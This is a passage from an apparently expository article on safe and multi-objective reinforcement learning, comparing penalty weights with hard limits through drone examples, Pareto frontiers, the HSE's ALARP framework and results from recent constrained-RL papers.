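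Sweeping limits, known as the epsilon-constraint method, replaces the weight with a series of caps. The designer maximises parcels with damage of at most $0, then $2, $4 and so on up to $18. If the policy may choose at random, the ten optimisations yield ten different points:

| Damage limit | $0 | $2 | $4 | $6 | $8 | $10 | $12 | $14 | $16 | $18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 30 |

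Each column is an ordinary fixed-limit problem, so any method for constrained decision processes can solve it. Solving all of them lets the operator compare the columns. Each extra dollar of damage allows two more parcels up to $8, but only 0.4 more after that. An operator who had set only a $13 limit would have got 28 parcels without learning that the last $5 of damage added just two of them.

Both sweeps waste effort because the designer must choose the settings without knowing which policies they will return. If the operator rules out random choices, for instance, the same ten limits return only the three corner policies, so seven of the ten optimisations are repeats.

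Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, avoid sweeping when the whole decision process is known. They proved that neighbouring corners of the frontier almost always differ by the action in a single state. In the drone example, changing the action in calm air turns "always slow" into "fast in calm air only", and then changing the action in gusts gives "always fast". Their algorithm finds one corner by ordinary optimisation, checks every policy that differs from it in one state, keeps those that belong to the frontier and repeats from each of them. In the toy model with 1,000 states and three actions, each corner has 2,000 such neighbours, a manageable number compared with the 3^1,000 possible policies. The algorithm found the complete frontier in every test, but the tests had at most eight states and seven actions.

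### Measuring the distance from an ideal

Tchebycheff scalarization replaces the weighted sum with the largest weighted shortfall. The designer first notes the best value that each objective could reach on its own, p₁, p₂ and so on, and then chooses the policy with the smallest value of

max over i of wᵢ (pᵢ − Vᵢ)

where Vᵢ is the policy's result on objective i and wᵢ is the weight of that objective.

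For the drone with four settings, the ideal is 70 deliveries and a 0.1% chance of a crash. Suppose the designer counts each missing delivery as 1 and each additional percentage point of risk as 10, then scores each setting by the larger of its two shortfalls. Setting A falls short by 30 on deliveries and 0 on risk, so it scores 30. B has shortfalls of 10 and 4 and scores 10, C has 9 and 8 and scores 9, and D has 0 and 19 and scores 19. C is chosen because it has the lowest score, although no penalty weight would select it. More generally, *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem that the right weights in a formula of this kind can recover any point on the frontier.

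When results vary from run to run, the designer also has to decide whether to average them before or after combining the objectives. Suppose one design scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety in half its runs, and the reverse in the other half, while a second design always scores 4 on both. If the combined score is the lower of the two, averaging first gives the erratic design 5 and the steady one 4. Combining the scores within each run first gives the erratic design 0, while the steady one still gets 4. Tu and colleagues recommend averaging first when only the total over many runs matters, and combining first when every run has to go well. Safety usually calls for combining first, because later safe runs don't undo a crash.

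### Closing in on the frontier step by step

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) introduces Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), an algorithm that sets its own limits and tracks how much of the frontier it could still be missing. It works with policies that never choose at random, which designers may prefer in safety-critical systems because a random choice can be catastrophic.

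IPRO uses a solver, usually a reinforcement learning algorithm, to search for a policy that beats a given result on every objective. If the solver succeeds, it returns a policy that no other policy beats on every objective. The four drone settings can stand in for the policies, with risk now expressed as crashes per 1,000 days: 1 for A, 5 for B, 9 for C and 20 for D.

IPRO first optimises each objective alone, which yields A for safety and D for deliveries. These two settings define a box from 40 to 70 deliveries and from 1 to 20 crashes. Any undiscovered point on the frontier must lie inside this box.

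Next, IPRO gives the solver the worst corner of the box, so the solver has to find a setting with more than 40 deliveries and fewer than 20 crashes. The solver returns B, which rules out two regions. Any setting with fewer deliveries and more crashes than B is worse on both measures, and a setting with more deliveries and fewer crashes can't exist, since the solver would have returned it instead. Two smaller boxes remain, one between A and B and one between B and D. IPRO repeats the procedure on the larger box.

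| Result to beat | Solver returns | Largest possible gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A and D | 19 |
| 40 deliveries, 20 crashes | B | 10 |
| 60 deliveries, 20 crashes | C | 9 |
| 61 deliveries, 20 crashes | nothing | 4 |
| 40 deliveries, 5 crashes | nothing | 1 |
| 60 deliveries, 9 crashes | nothing | 0 |

The last column shows how far any undiscovered point could be from the nearest one already found, counting one delivery and one crash per 1,000 days as equal distances. A failed search is also useful because it closes a box. A designer who is content with a gap of 5 can stop after the third search.

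In experiments, IPRO matched or outperformed methods that need extra assumptions about the frontier or the environment. Its guarantee assumes a reliable solver, but a neural network may fail to find a policy that exists, and IPRO then wrongly closes a box. Röpke and colleagues added a procedure that corrects this error if a later result contradicts the earlier one, but such a result may never appear.

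Each search in the table is also a problem with limits, so the two approaches differ less in their mathematics than in whether anyone sees the results under other limits before choosing.

### Answers for every confidence level at once

Showing the frontier works especially well for chance constraints. With normally distributed costs, a plan needs a budget of its mean cost plus z standard deviations, and only z depends on the permitted probability. Suppose a drone company has three maintenance plans:

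| Plan | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Budget needed at 20% | At 5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $80,000 | $10,000 | **$88,400** | $96,400 | $110,900 |
| Q | $84,000 | $7,000 | $89,900 | **$95,500** | $105,600 |
| R | $90,000 | $4,500 | $93,800 | $97,400 | **$103,900** |

The cheapest plan depends on the permitted probability, but a plan with a higher mean and a higher variance than another cannot be the cheapest at any permitted probability up to 50%. The company can therefore compute the frontier of mean against variance once and later look up the best plan for any such probability. *Runtime Analysis of Single- and Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2021) made this point for problems with two objectives.

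Neumann and Witt (2023), in *3-Objective Pareto Optimization for Problems with Chance Constraints*, extended the method to three objectives. Their test problem was to find the cheapest set of locations in a network that covers every location, meaning that each one is either chosen or next to a chosen one. For example, a company might want a depot in or beside every district at the lowest cost. Costs were random, and the third objective was the number of locations covered.

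They used evolutionary search, which improves a population of solutions by small random changes. Each solution is a string of ones and zeros that records which locations it includes. At each step the algorithm copies a random member of the population and flips each digit with a small probability. It discards the copy if some member dominates it. Otherwise it keeps the copy and removes every member that is no better than the copy on any objective. The surviving solutions form an approximate frontier.

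The third objective helps because it lets the search keep incomplete solutions. Neumann and Witt proved that, for a simpler problem that only requires a minimum number of items, the search can then build every solution it needs by adding one item at a time. In the experiments, one run of ten million steps gave answers for ten confidence levels, ranging from a 20% chance of exceeding the stated cost to a one in 10^16 chance.

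In a network of 379 locations with equal variances, adding the third objective to one version of the algorithm lowered the cost at 99% confidence by about 7%. When the variances differed, the reduction was only 1%, which could easily be chance, and the average population grew from at most 69 solutions to 5,531. *Sliding Window 3-Objective Pareto Optimization for Problems with Chance Constraints* (2024) dealt with this growth by searching only a moving slice of the population, and found solutions that cost over 10% less on one large network.

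The answers for extreme confidence levels are suspect. A user can read off the best plan for a one in 10^16 chance as easily as for one in five, but the first answer is meaningful only if real costs follow the bell curve that far into its tail.

### One policy with a dial

Evolutionary search produces a set of solutions, which makes it hard for a user to specify a particular trade-off directly, as *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes. Many recent methods instead train a single neural network that takes the desired trade-off as an input along with the state. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies this approach to humanoid robots, so users can change the trade-off weights after training and get different behaviour from the same network. For language models, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that one model with the preference written into its prompt reached a frontier comparable to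 that of separate models trained for each preference.

With a weighted sum, a tiny turn of such a dial can make the policy jump from one corner of the frontier to another, as the drone does at a weight of 0.4. To address this, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, used a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff formula. They proved that, for small models with known states, every setting of the dial leads to exactly one result on the frontier and small turns cause small changes.

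They then tested a neural network version against five other methods on eight simulated tasks. On hypervolume, the size of the region that the discovered points dominate, their method had an average rank of 1.75 out of six, compared with 4.25 for weighted sums. On usefulness averaged across many preferences, its lead was small enough to be chance (an average rank of 3.12 against 3.88). Another method, which trains several policies, spaced its points more evenly.

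These results are encouraging for users who want a broad choice, but they don't show how well the dial works at its cautious end. The proof of smooth changes requires every objective to have some minimum weight, and it doesn't cover neural networks. Both measures also describe the frontier as a whole, so a method could rank well and still perform poorly at the few settings a safety-minded operator would use, which is why an operator should test the chosen setting separately.

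### A frontier drawn from 25 scenarios

The examples so far have mostly assumed that the risk of each option is known. In 2024, NASA and the certification company DNV set engineers a challenge without this assumption. It represents a safety-critical system with little data. Two of the system's inputs varied at random, three had fixed but unknown values, and the engineers chose three control settings. They had a computer model and could run up to ten tests on the "real" system.

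In *Uncertainty Quantification and design optimization using multi-objective optimization techniques*, Reynoso-Meza, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) first estimated the unknown values, then used evolutionary search to find control settings with high performance, low variability and a good worst-case margin on the safety constraints. They calculated all three from 25 random scenarios. They then recalculated the results with 100 scenarios and removed every design that another now dominated, which left three. After checking these in a more accurate model, they selected the one that performed best, and noted that mission analysts might prefer a different balance of performance and risk.

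The second round of testing was a sensible precaution, because 25 scenarios can easily miss rare failures, and the "worst case" in such a study is only the worst among the scenarios tested. A failure that occurs in 1% of scenarios has a 78% chance of not appearing in 25 of them, and a 37% chance of not appearing in 100.

Searching for the frontier makes the error worse because it favours lucky designs. Suppose ten designs perform equally well and each fails in 5% of scenarios. After 25 scenarios each, about three of them will have had no failures and will appear on the frontier as the safest. Retesting on new scenarios exposes much of this luck, but confirming a very low risk takes far more data. To be 95% confident that a drone's daily chance of a crash is no more than 0.1%, as in setting A, an operator would need about 3,000 days without a crash.

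A fixed limit also requires reliable estimates, but the designer can concentrate testing on designs close to the limit. An accurate curve requires testing designs along its whole length, including many that nobody will choose.

### Too many objectives, too many options

The maximum number of searches that IPRO could need, as calculated by Röpke and colleagues, rises steeply with the number of objectives. If the designer divides each objective's range into 20 steps, the maximum is 39 searches for two objectives, 1,141 for three and 723,901 for five. At an hour of training per search, these would take less than two days, about seven weeks and more than 80 years. These are worst cases, but a designer who wants to treat injuries, property damage, noise, speed and cost as separate objectives can't count on seeing the full frontier.

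Adding objectives also makes the frontier less useful as a filter, because an option only has to do well on one objective to avoid being dominated. If 100 options have unrelated random scores, about five of them will be on the frontier with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. Nobody can sensibly compare 44 options on five scales, let alone the thousands of solutions in some of Neumann and Witt's populations. The designer then has to combine some objectives or put limits on them, and either step involves advance judgement that the frontier was supposed to postpone.

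### Somebody still has to choose

Even a perfect curve with two objectives doesn't identify the best point. The decision-support argument relies on people recognising what they want when they see it. Fischhoff and colleagues warned that people may not have settled preferences on new and complicated questions, and that subtle features of how someone poses the question can influence their answers. An operator might accept "a 99.1% chance of a day without a crash" and reject "nine crashes in every 1,000 days", although both describe setting C.

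Letting users choose more than once can help. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) also describes interactive decision support, in which the system learns about the user's preferences and the environment at the same time, and a "review and adjust" version, in which the user can revise the choice later. These methods are useful when a bad choice does little damage, such as making a train timetable slow, but less suitable when the first bad choice could kill someone. They also don't stop a company from adjusting its preferences to suit a product it already wants to release, which is the main danger that a limit set in advance guards against.

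Whoever prepares the curve also influences the decision. Fischhoff and colleagues observed that how people define a problem, including which options they consider, often determines what they decide. With all four settings on the chart, an operator can see that B offers 60 deliveries at a quarter of D's risk. If the company's engineers leave out B and C, the operator must choose between A's 40 deliveries and D's 70, and D looks much more attractive.

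## Combining them: limits on the outside, trade-offs within

An operator can also use a limit and a trade-off together. In the example of the drone with four settings, the operator could first rule out every setting with more than a 1% daily chance of a crash, then choose among the rest by counting each crash as the loss of 500 deliveries. The operator would choose setting C using only the limit, and D using only the trade-off. Using both, the operator would choose B, because the limit rules out D and, at 500 deliveries per crash, C's one extra delivery isn't worth the added risk.

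### The British approach to industrial risk

The best-known mixture of this kind comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. The HSE published its tolerability framework in 1988 for nuclear power stations and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The framework sorts risks by the yearly chance that they kill a particular person.

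| Region | Workers | Public | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | In between | In between | Reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk low, usually with no further measures |

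The duty in the middle region is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Its meaning goes back to a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when an unsupported part of a mine roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

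For example, 50 factory workers might each face a 1 in 5,000 yearly risk of death from a machine, which a guard would reduce to 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years, the guard would prevent 0.15 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £300,000, and at a price of £600,000 it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the company would probably have to buy it. The HSE has no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but in evidence to a public inquiry in the 1980s it suggested that companies should spend up to three times the benefit to protect workers. For the public it suggested a factor of two where the risk is low and ten where it is high.

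These factors can decide the outcome. If a drone crash is as bad as losing 1,000 deliveries, then with a factor of three the operator must give up as many as 3,000 deliveries to prevent one crash. The operator therefore has to move from C to B, which means losing 250 deliveries for each crash prevented, but may stay at B because moving to A would mean losing 5,000. With a factor of ten, the operator would have to fly A.

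The framework addresses two common complaints. A large benefit can't normally justify a risk above the upper limit, and a company can't ignore a cheap improvement just because it already meets that limit. Some AI developers also set limits and weigh benefits in their risk policies.

### The best options among the safe ones

Engineers often have several objectives besides safety, such as speed and energy use. For these cases, *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) defines the safe Pareto frontier as the set of policies that stay within every limit and that no other such policy dominates. Unlike ALARP, this combination gives no credit for reducing risk below the limit, so the only trade-offs are among the other objectives.

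Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that deleting the unsafe policies from the ordinary frontier generally doesn't give the safe frontier, because an unsafe policy can dominate a safe one and keep it off the ordinary frontier. An invented choice of drone routes, with a limit of 1%, illustrates this.

| Route | Deliveries a day | Energy a day | Daily chance of a crash |
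|---|---|---|---|
| Over the town | 70 | 20 kWh | 2% |
| Along the river | 60 | 25 kWh | 0.5% |
| Along the railway | 50 | 22 kWh | 0.4% |
| Nearby customers only | 40 | 15 kWh | 0.3% |

The town route dominates both the river and railway routes on deliveries and energy, so the ordinary frontier contains only the town route and the nearby customers. If the operator then deletes the town route for exceeding the risk limit, only the nearby customers remain, with 40 deliveries a day, even though the river route offers 60 within the limit. The safe frontier contains all three safe routes, since none of them dominates another.

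Treating crash risk as a third objective would avoid the mistake here. All four routes would then be on the frontier, and deleting the first would leave the right three. But a third objective makes the frontier much harder to compute, and some of the computation goes into policies the operator may not use.

### Learning without breaking the limit

Li and colleagues instead search only among safe policies from the start. Their method suits training in the real world, where every unsafe attempt could hurt someone. The user weights each objective, and the algorithm minimises a smoothed Tchebycheff score that uses the best values safe policies can reach as the ideal. They proved that varying the weights, as long as all are positive, yields every policy on the safe frontier and no others. The proof assumes that policies can choose actions at random.

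The algorithm has to try new policies to learn about them, before anyone knows whether they are safe. It therefore combines optimistic estimates of reward, which encourage exploration, with pessimistic estimates of cost. It also needs one policy already known to be safe by some margin.

Before each run, the algorithm calculates the highest plausible cost U of the new policy. If U exceeds the limit τ, it runs the known safe policy, which has an expected cost of γ, with probability

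ψ = (U − τ) / (U − γ)

and runs the new policy otherwise. With a limit of 10, a safe policy that costs 4 and a new one that might cost 16, ψ is 6/12. The algorithm then tosses a fair coin, and the average cost is at most 10. As data accumulate, the cost estimates become less pessimistic and the algorithm relies less on the old policy.

Li and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this procedure has "zero constraint violation" throughout training. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the limit applies to expected cost and the average includes the coin toss. In the example, half of the runs use a policy that might cost 16 on average. "With high probability" refers to a separate risk, which *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for a similar guarantee: bad luck in the learning itself, such as badly misleading data.

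The guaranteed gap between the final policy and the best safe one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of runs, so halving the gap takes four times as many runs. A second version of the algorithm explores safely before the user has chosen any weights, then computes a safe policy for whatever weights the user picks. This is perhaps the neatest way to combine the two approaches, since the limit applies from the first run and the user can compare trade-offs afterwards.

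Requiring a known safe policy is a serious restriction. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller with a strict speed limit, but other systems may have no obvious equivalent. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, the algorithm can estimate the cost by running the policy repeatedly. The number of runs this could take roughly quadruples when the gap between the policy's cost and the limit is halved.

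If the designer knows no safe policy, the algorithm has to find one by trial and error and may break the limit along the way. Li and colleagues proved that the total violation then stays below a constant, however long training continues, but that constant could be enormous. With 1,000 states, three actions, ten steps per run and a margin of one unit of cost, their formula for a sufficient number of runs gives about 30 billion, even with its constant and logarithmic factors left out. This is a worst-case figure and a real search might be far shorter, but the paper has no experiments to check it against.

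The earlier method of Gu and colleagues can start from any policy. It improves the objectives while the policy meets every limit, and when the policy breaks one, it adjusts the policy to reduce the violation. It corrects violations only after they occur, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a road.

### A planner that keeps curves to obey a limit

A system can use trade-off curves to stay within a limit even if nobody looks at them. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the present state and stores them as a branching tree. For each branch, the planner keeps a curve of the highest estimated reward at each level of future cost, instead of the single estimated value that ordinary tree search keeps.

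To choose an action, the planner finds the corners of the curve on either side of its remaining cost budget. If one action leads to 26 parcels at an expected cost of $8, another leads to 30 parcels at $18, and the budget is $13, the planner picks between them with equal probability, which makes the expected cost exactly $13.

The planner has to revise the budget after every step. Suppose the budget is $10 on average and a route is equally likely to lead to clear air or a storm. The plan is to spend $2 in clear air and $18 in a storm. If the air turns out to be clear, Threshold UCT cuts the budget to $2. If the budget stayed at $10, the planner could spend $10 in clear air and $18 in storms, which would average $14.

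Kurečka and colleagues compared it with two other planners. CC-POMCP uses a single penalty weight that it adjusts as it goes, so it explores the wrong futures while the weight is wrong. RAMCP ignores cost during the search and applies the limit only when it picks an action. In one test, a vehicle drove through a simulated Manhattan, earning rewards for maintenance jobs and incurring a cost of 0.1 for each job it finished late.

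Threshold UCT's average cost was within the limit in about 74% of the Manhattan set-ups, and it passed a looser statistical test, which allowed an extra 0.05, or half a late job, in all of them. CC-POMCP stayed within the limit more often by refusing almost every job, and Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much. RAMCP often earned high rewards, but its budget sometimes grew so large that the limit had practically no effect.

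With enough simulations before each action, Threshold UCT can in theory keep the expected cost as close to the limit as the designer wants. In Manhattan it had time for only about 390 simulations per action, which may explain some of the failures.

### One policy for many limits

A planner can accept a new limit at any time, but most trained policies have one limit built in. That is inconvenient for a car that needs a stricter limit in a crowded city than on an empty motorway. Yao, Liu and colleagues trained a single policy that takes the limit as an input (*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

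Yao and colleagues' method first estimates how the future reward and cost of each action depend on the limit. For each of many limits, it then calculates which actions earn the most reward while respecting that limit, and trains the policy to imitate them. They collected data under limits of 20, 40 and 60, and tested the policy at thirteen limits from 10 to 70. Across five simulated tasks, the policy's average excess over the limit ranged from 0.2 to 3.1. Two standard algorithms that simply received the limit as an extra input exceeded it by 2.8 to 23.7. An excess of 3 is minor at a limit of 70 but serious at 10, and an average over thirteen limits doesn't show at which limits the excess occurred.

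Yao and colleagues also tried blending the outputs of two policies they had trained for nearby limits. This worked fairly well for simple robots but failed in one drone task, with an average excess of 48. Blending could go wrong when one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, because the average steers straight into it. Choosing one of the policies at random before each run would avoid this.

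Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar policy entirely from recorded data, so it took no risks during training. The policy is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It predicts the next action from recent states and actions and from two targets, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. A user might request a reward of 80 at a cost of at most 10, and both numbers count down during the run.

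A request for a reward of 80 and a cost of 10 may be impossible to meet. If the best recorded run with a cost of 10 or less earned a reward of only 60, the network has to miss one of the targets, and it might miss the one for cost. Liu and colleagues therefore added copies of the best safe runs with false labels. Here, the copy would be labeled with a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, so the network learns to fall back on that run when the targets conflict. With a limit of 10, the network's average cost in five tasks was between 45% and 88% of the limit, compared with between 135% and 189% without the false labels.

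Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that this design still treats a limit too much like a reward, as a target to aim for rather than a boundary to stay inside. A network given a cost target of 10 tends to imitate recorded runs that cost about 10. There may be few of these, and small errors in copying them can break the limit. Su and colleagues discard every run above the limit and relabel the rest as costing exactly 10, so a careful run with a cost of 4 also serves as an example. Their policies met the limit in 35 of 38 tasks. The drawback is that each policy is trained for one fixed limit, so the user can no longer adjust it.

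Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, kept the adjustable limit and added a self-adjusting penalty on cost during training. They also proved a bound on how far this type of policy's results can stray from the requested reward and cost. The bound becomes more than 80 times looser if the requested combination appears in one recorded run in a thousand instead of one in ten. High rewards at very low cost are likely to be rare in recorded data, so the policy may be least reliable for users who ask for the strictest limits. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents agents that accept a cost budget and also adapt to unfamiliar tasks without further training.

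A policy that accepts any limit can also produce a trade-off curve with little extra work. The operator can run it at thirteen limits and record the reward at each. The curve helps in choosing a limit, but a limit hardly binds an operator who can raise it whenever it becomes inconvenient. If the limit is meant to restrain the operator, someone else has to control it.

### Where the outer limit comes from

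An outer limit marks the risks that no ordinary benefit can justify, but whoever sets it often looks at the trade-offs first. The HSE's figure of 1 in 1,000, for example, was roughly the highest risk that workers in Britain's most dangerous industries ordinarily accepted.

Similarly, researchers testing algorithms typically set a separate cost limit for each task based on its difficulty, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026). When the paper's experiments used a limit of 20 for every task, rewards on two robot tasks fell to nearly zero with all the methods. Separate limits are useful for comparing algorithms, because a test that they all fail can't show which is better. But they are less suitable as a safety standard, since a harder task would get a looser limit merely for being harder, even though sometimes the robot shouldn't do the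 task at all.

The choice inside the limit can matter as much. For workers, the HSE's tolerable region runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, so two companies can be inside it while one exposes its staff to hundreds of times the risk that the other does. A company's place in that range depends on the value it puts on preventing a death and on what counts as grossly disproportionate.

In *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) let users pick a few examples of good behaviour, such as recordings of cautious driving, instead of choosing numbers. The algorithm infers the weights and safety requirements from these examples, with a deliberate bias towards safety. Picking examples is probably easier than picking numbers, but it leaves the limit vague. Recordings with an average cost of 4 are consistent with a limit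 of 4, but also with a limit of 10 that the drivers never came near. Whoever selects the recordings is still choosing a level of risk, but without stating a figure that others could dispute.

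## Do the two approaches reach the same policies?

An operator who tries many penalty weights and one who tries many limits are exploring the same trade-off, and they often find the same policies. But in the example of the drone with four settings, a 1% limit led to setting C and no weight did. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the trade-off curve and on whether the operator may choose between policies at random.

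Going from a weight to a limit always works. Suppose a policy has the highest score when each unit of cost carries a penalty λ, and its cost is c. Any other policy with a cost of c or less has no larger a total penalty, so if it earned more reward, its score would be higher, which is impossible. The first policy therefore earns the most reward possible under a limit of c. In *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, the physicist Hugh Everett (1963) called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one. He also warned that it may not find a solution to every problem, and this difficulty arises in going from a limit to a weight.

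### When every limit has a matching weight

Suppose a drone has a continuous speed dial instead of four settings, and a daily crash risk of r percentage points allows 60√r deliveries. Each risk limit on this curve then leads to the same speed as its own penalty on risk. Under a limit of 1%, the operator makes 60 deliveries. A penalty of 30 deliveries per percentage point leads to the same speed, because the score 60√r − 30r is highest at r = 1. A limit of 0.25% allows 30 deliveries and matches a penalty of 60 per percentage point.

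The reason is that the problem is convex. A function is convex if its value at the midpoint between any two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points, so its graph is a valley and not a hill. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, state the general result. Let f(x) be the lost performance and g(x) the harm at setting x, both smooth and convex, with x ranging over a convex set. Let x\* be the best setting with harm at or below the limit, and suppose that it isn't at the edge of the set and has a Lagrange multiplier λ\*. Then x\* also minimises

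f(x) + λ\* g(x)

At x\*, the slope of f plus λ\* times the slope of g is zero. This sum is the slope of the penalised function, which is convex. A convex function is lowest where its slope is zero, so x\* minimises the penalised function.

The multiplier is the slope of the frontier at the limit, or how fast performance rises as the operator loosens the limit. Raising the drone's limit from 1% to 1.1% increases deliveries from 60 to 62.9. This gain of 2.9 is close to the 3 predicted by a slope of 30 deliveries per percentage point. If the limit is so loose that it doesn't affect the choice, the multiplier is zero.

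### Why no weight selects setting C

In the opening example, A scores highest when the penalty is above 50 deliveries per percentage point of risk, D scores highest below about 6.7, and B scores highest in between. C beats B only if the penalty is below 2.5 and beats D only if it is above about 8.2, so C can never beat both.

On a chart of deliveries against risk, C lies below the straight line from B to D. At C's risk of 0.9%, the line passes through 62.7 deliveries, but C makes only 61. Maximising a weighted score is like lowering a sloping ruler onto the chart until it touches a point. Depending on its slope, the ruler touches A, B or D first, but never C.

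*A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"* (1965) raised this kind of objection to Everett's method. In simple problems with a nonconvex objective, each weight gives an answer immediately, but there seemed to be no way to combine the answers into even a rough solution.

The drone operator can combine settings by changing them from day to day. Flying B on two days in three and D on the third gives an average of 63.3 deliveries at an average risk of 1%. Flying D on about 27% of days and B on the rest gives 62.7 deliveries at a risk of 0.9%, the same as C's. C is then no longer on the frontier, and an operator with a 1% limit would also stop using it. The limit and the weights give different results for C only because the operator had to pick one setting and keep it.

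### Whether to let chance decide

The mixture of B and D meets the 1% limit on average, but on every day the drone uses D, its crash risk is twice that limit. If the operator picks the setting each morning by tossing a weighted coin, the chance of a crash that day is 1% before the toss and either 0.5% or 2% after it. A rule of "at most 1% a day" doesn't specify whether the limit applies before or after the toss.

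Someone who lives under the flight path may not mind the mixture much, since it causes an average of 2.5 crashes in 250 days, compared with 2.25 for C. But someone who visits only on a D day bears twice the permitted risk, and could fairly object that the operator knew this before take-off. Averaging makes even less sense where harm jumps at a threshold. For example, a bridge that can carry ten tonnes isn't safe for lorries that alternate between five tonnes and fifteen, even though their average weight is ten.

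Randomness is also hard to defend to outsiders. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, writes that in many applications it is "just too hard to sell", because a company has to explain and answer for random decisions. Carefully controlling the random-number generator can make such a decision reproducible, but it doesn't make the decision easier to justify. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and notes that predictable policies also help several agents coordinate.

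Still, a policy may need very little randomness. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that with n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. The drone with a $13 damage limit, for example, randomises only in gusts. In some problems, randomising doesn't help at all. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty*, found that when the probabilities are known, a deterministic decision is optimal if the risk measure and the set of permitted options are both convex. For example, the operator of the drone with a speed dial gains nothing from randomising.

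An operator who bans random choices may lose performance, as the drone does with C, and also makes the best policy much harder to compute. Linear programming finds that policy efficiently when random choices are allowed, but without them, even checking whether any policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning a fast general method for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which no fast method is known.

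Szepesvári's proof, which follows work by Eugene Feinberg, uses the classic puzzle of whether a round trip through towns joined by one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state and each road an action, and the traveller earns 1 on every departure from the home town. With four towns and a discount factor of 1/2, a full round trip repeated forever earns 1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + … = 16/15. A traveller who returns home every three steps earns 8/7, and one who never returns earns 1. Two limits that require the total to be at least 16/15 and at most 16/15 therefore rule out every deterministic policy that doesn't solve the puzzle.

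The problem is easier with a single limit. McMahan devised an algorithm that respects the limit and gets as close to the best deterministic policy as the designer wants, in a reasonable time. It works for a limit on the expected cost or on the cost of every possible run. It doesn't work for chance constraints, which cap the probability of going over budget. For these, even finding an approximate answer is provably hard. A designer who wants a deterministic policy under a chance constraint may therefore have to settle for a method with no guarantee.

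### Why the right weight is not enough

Even if the designer accepts randomness, a weight may not identify the right policy. Szepesvári shows this with a process that has two states, left and right. Each step earns a reward, which the designer wants to maximise, and a second score, which could represent safety and must average at least zero.

| Step | Reward | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
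| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| Stay on the right | 1 | 1 |

To keep the calculation simple, Szepesvári sets the discount factor to 0, so that only the first step counts. Let β be the probability that the process starts on the left, and p the probability that the policy then stays there. The average reward is 1 − βp and the average second score is 1 − 2β + βp. The policy meets the limit if

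p ≥ (2β − 1) / β

Staying lowers the reward, so if β is above one half, the best policy stays with exactly this probability. With β = 0.8, it stays with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4. Of the two deterministic policies, always moving breaks the limit, and always staying earns 0.2, half as much as the random policy.

The best policy also depends on where the process is likely to start. With β = 0.6, it stays on the left only one time in three, although nothing about the left state has changed. More frequent starts on the right raise the average second score, which leaves room for more moves that lower it. In an ordinary decision process, one deterministic policy is best from every starting point. Here the starting point matters because the limit applies to an average, which may surprise designers. A hospital robot could be allowed to take more risks in one ward because it usually starts its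 shift in a safer one.

Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a weight λ on the second score. On the left, moving is then worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The best policy always moves when λ is below 1 and always stays when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, every value of p gives the same combined score. The correct weight is therefore 1 whether the designer needs p = 1/3 or p = 3/4, so knowing the weight doesn't help the designer find p.

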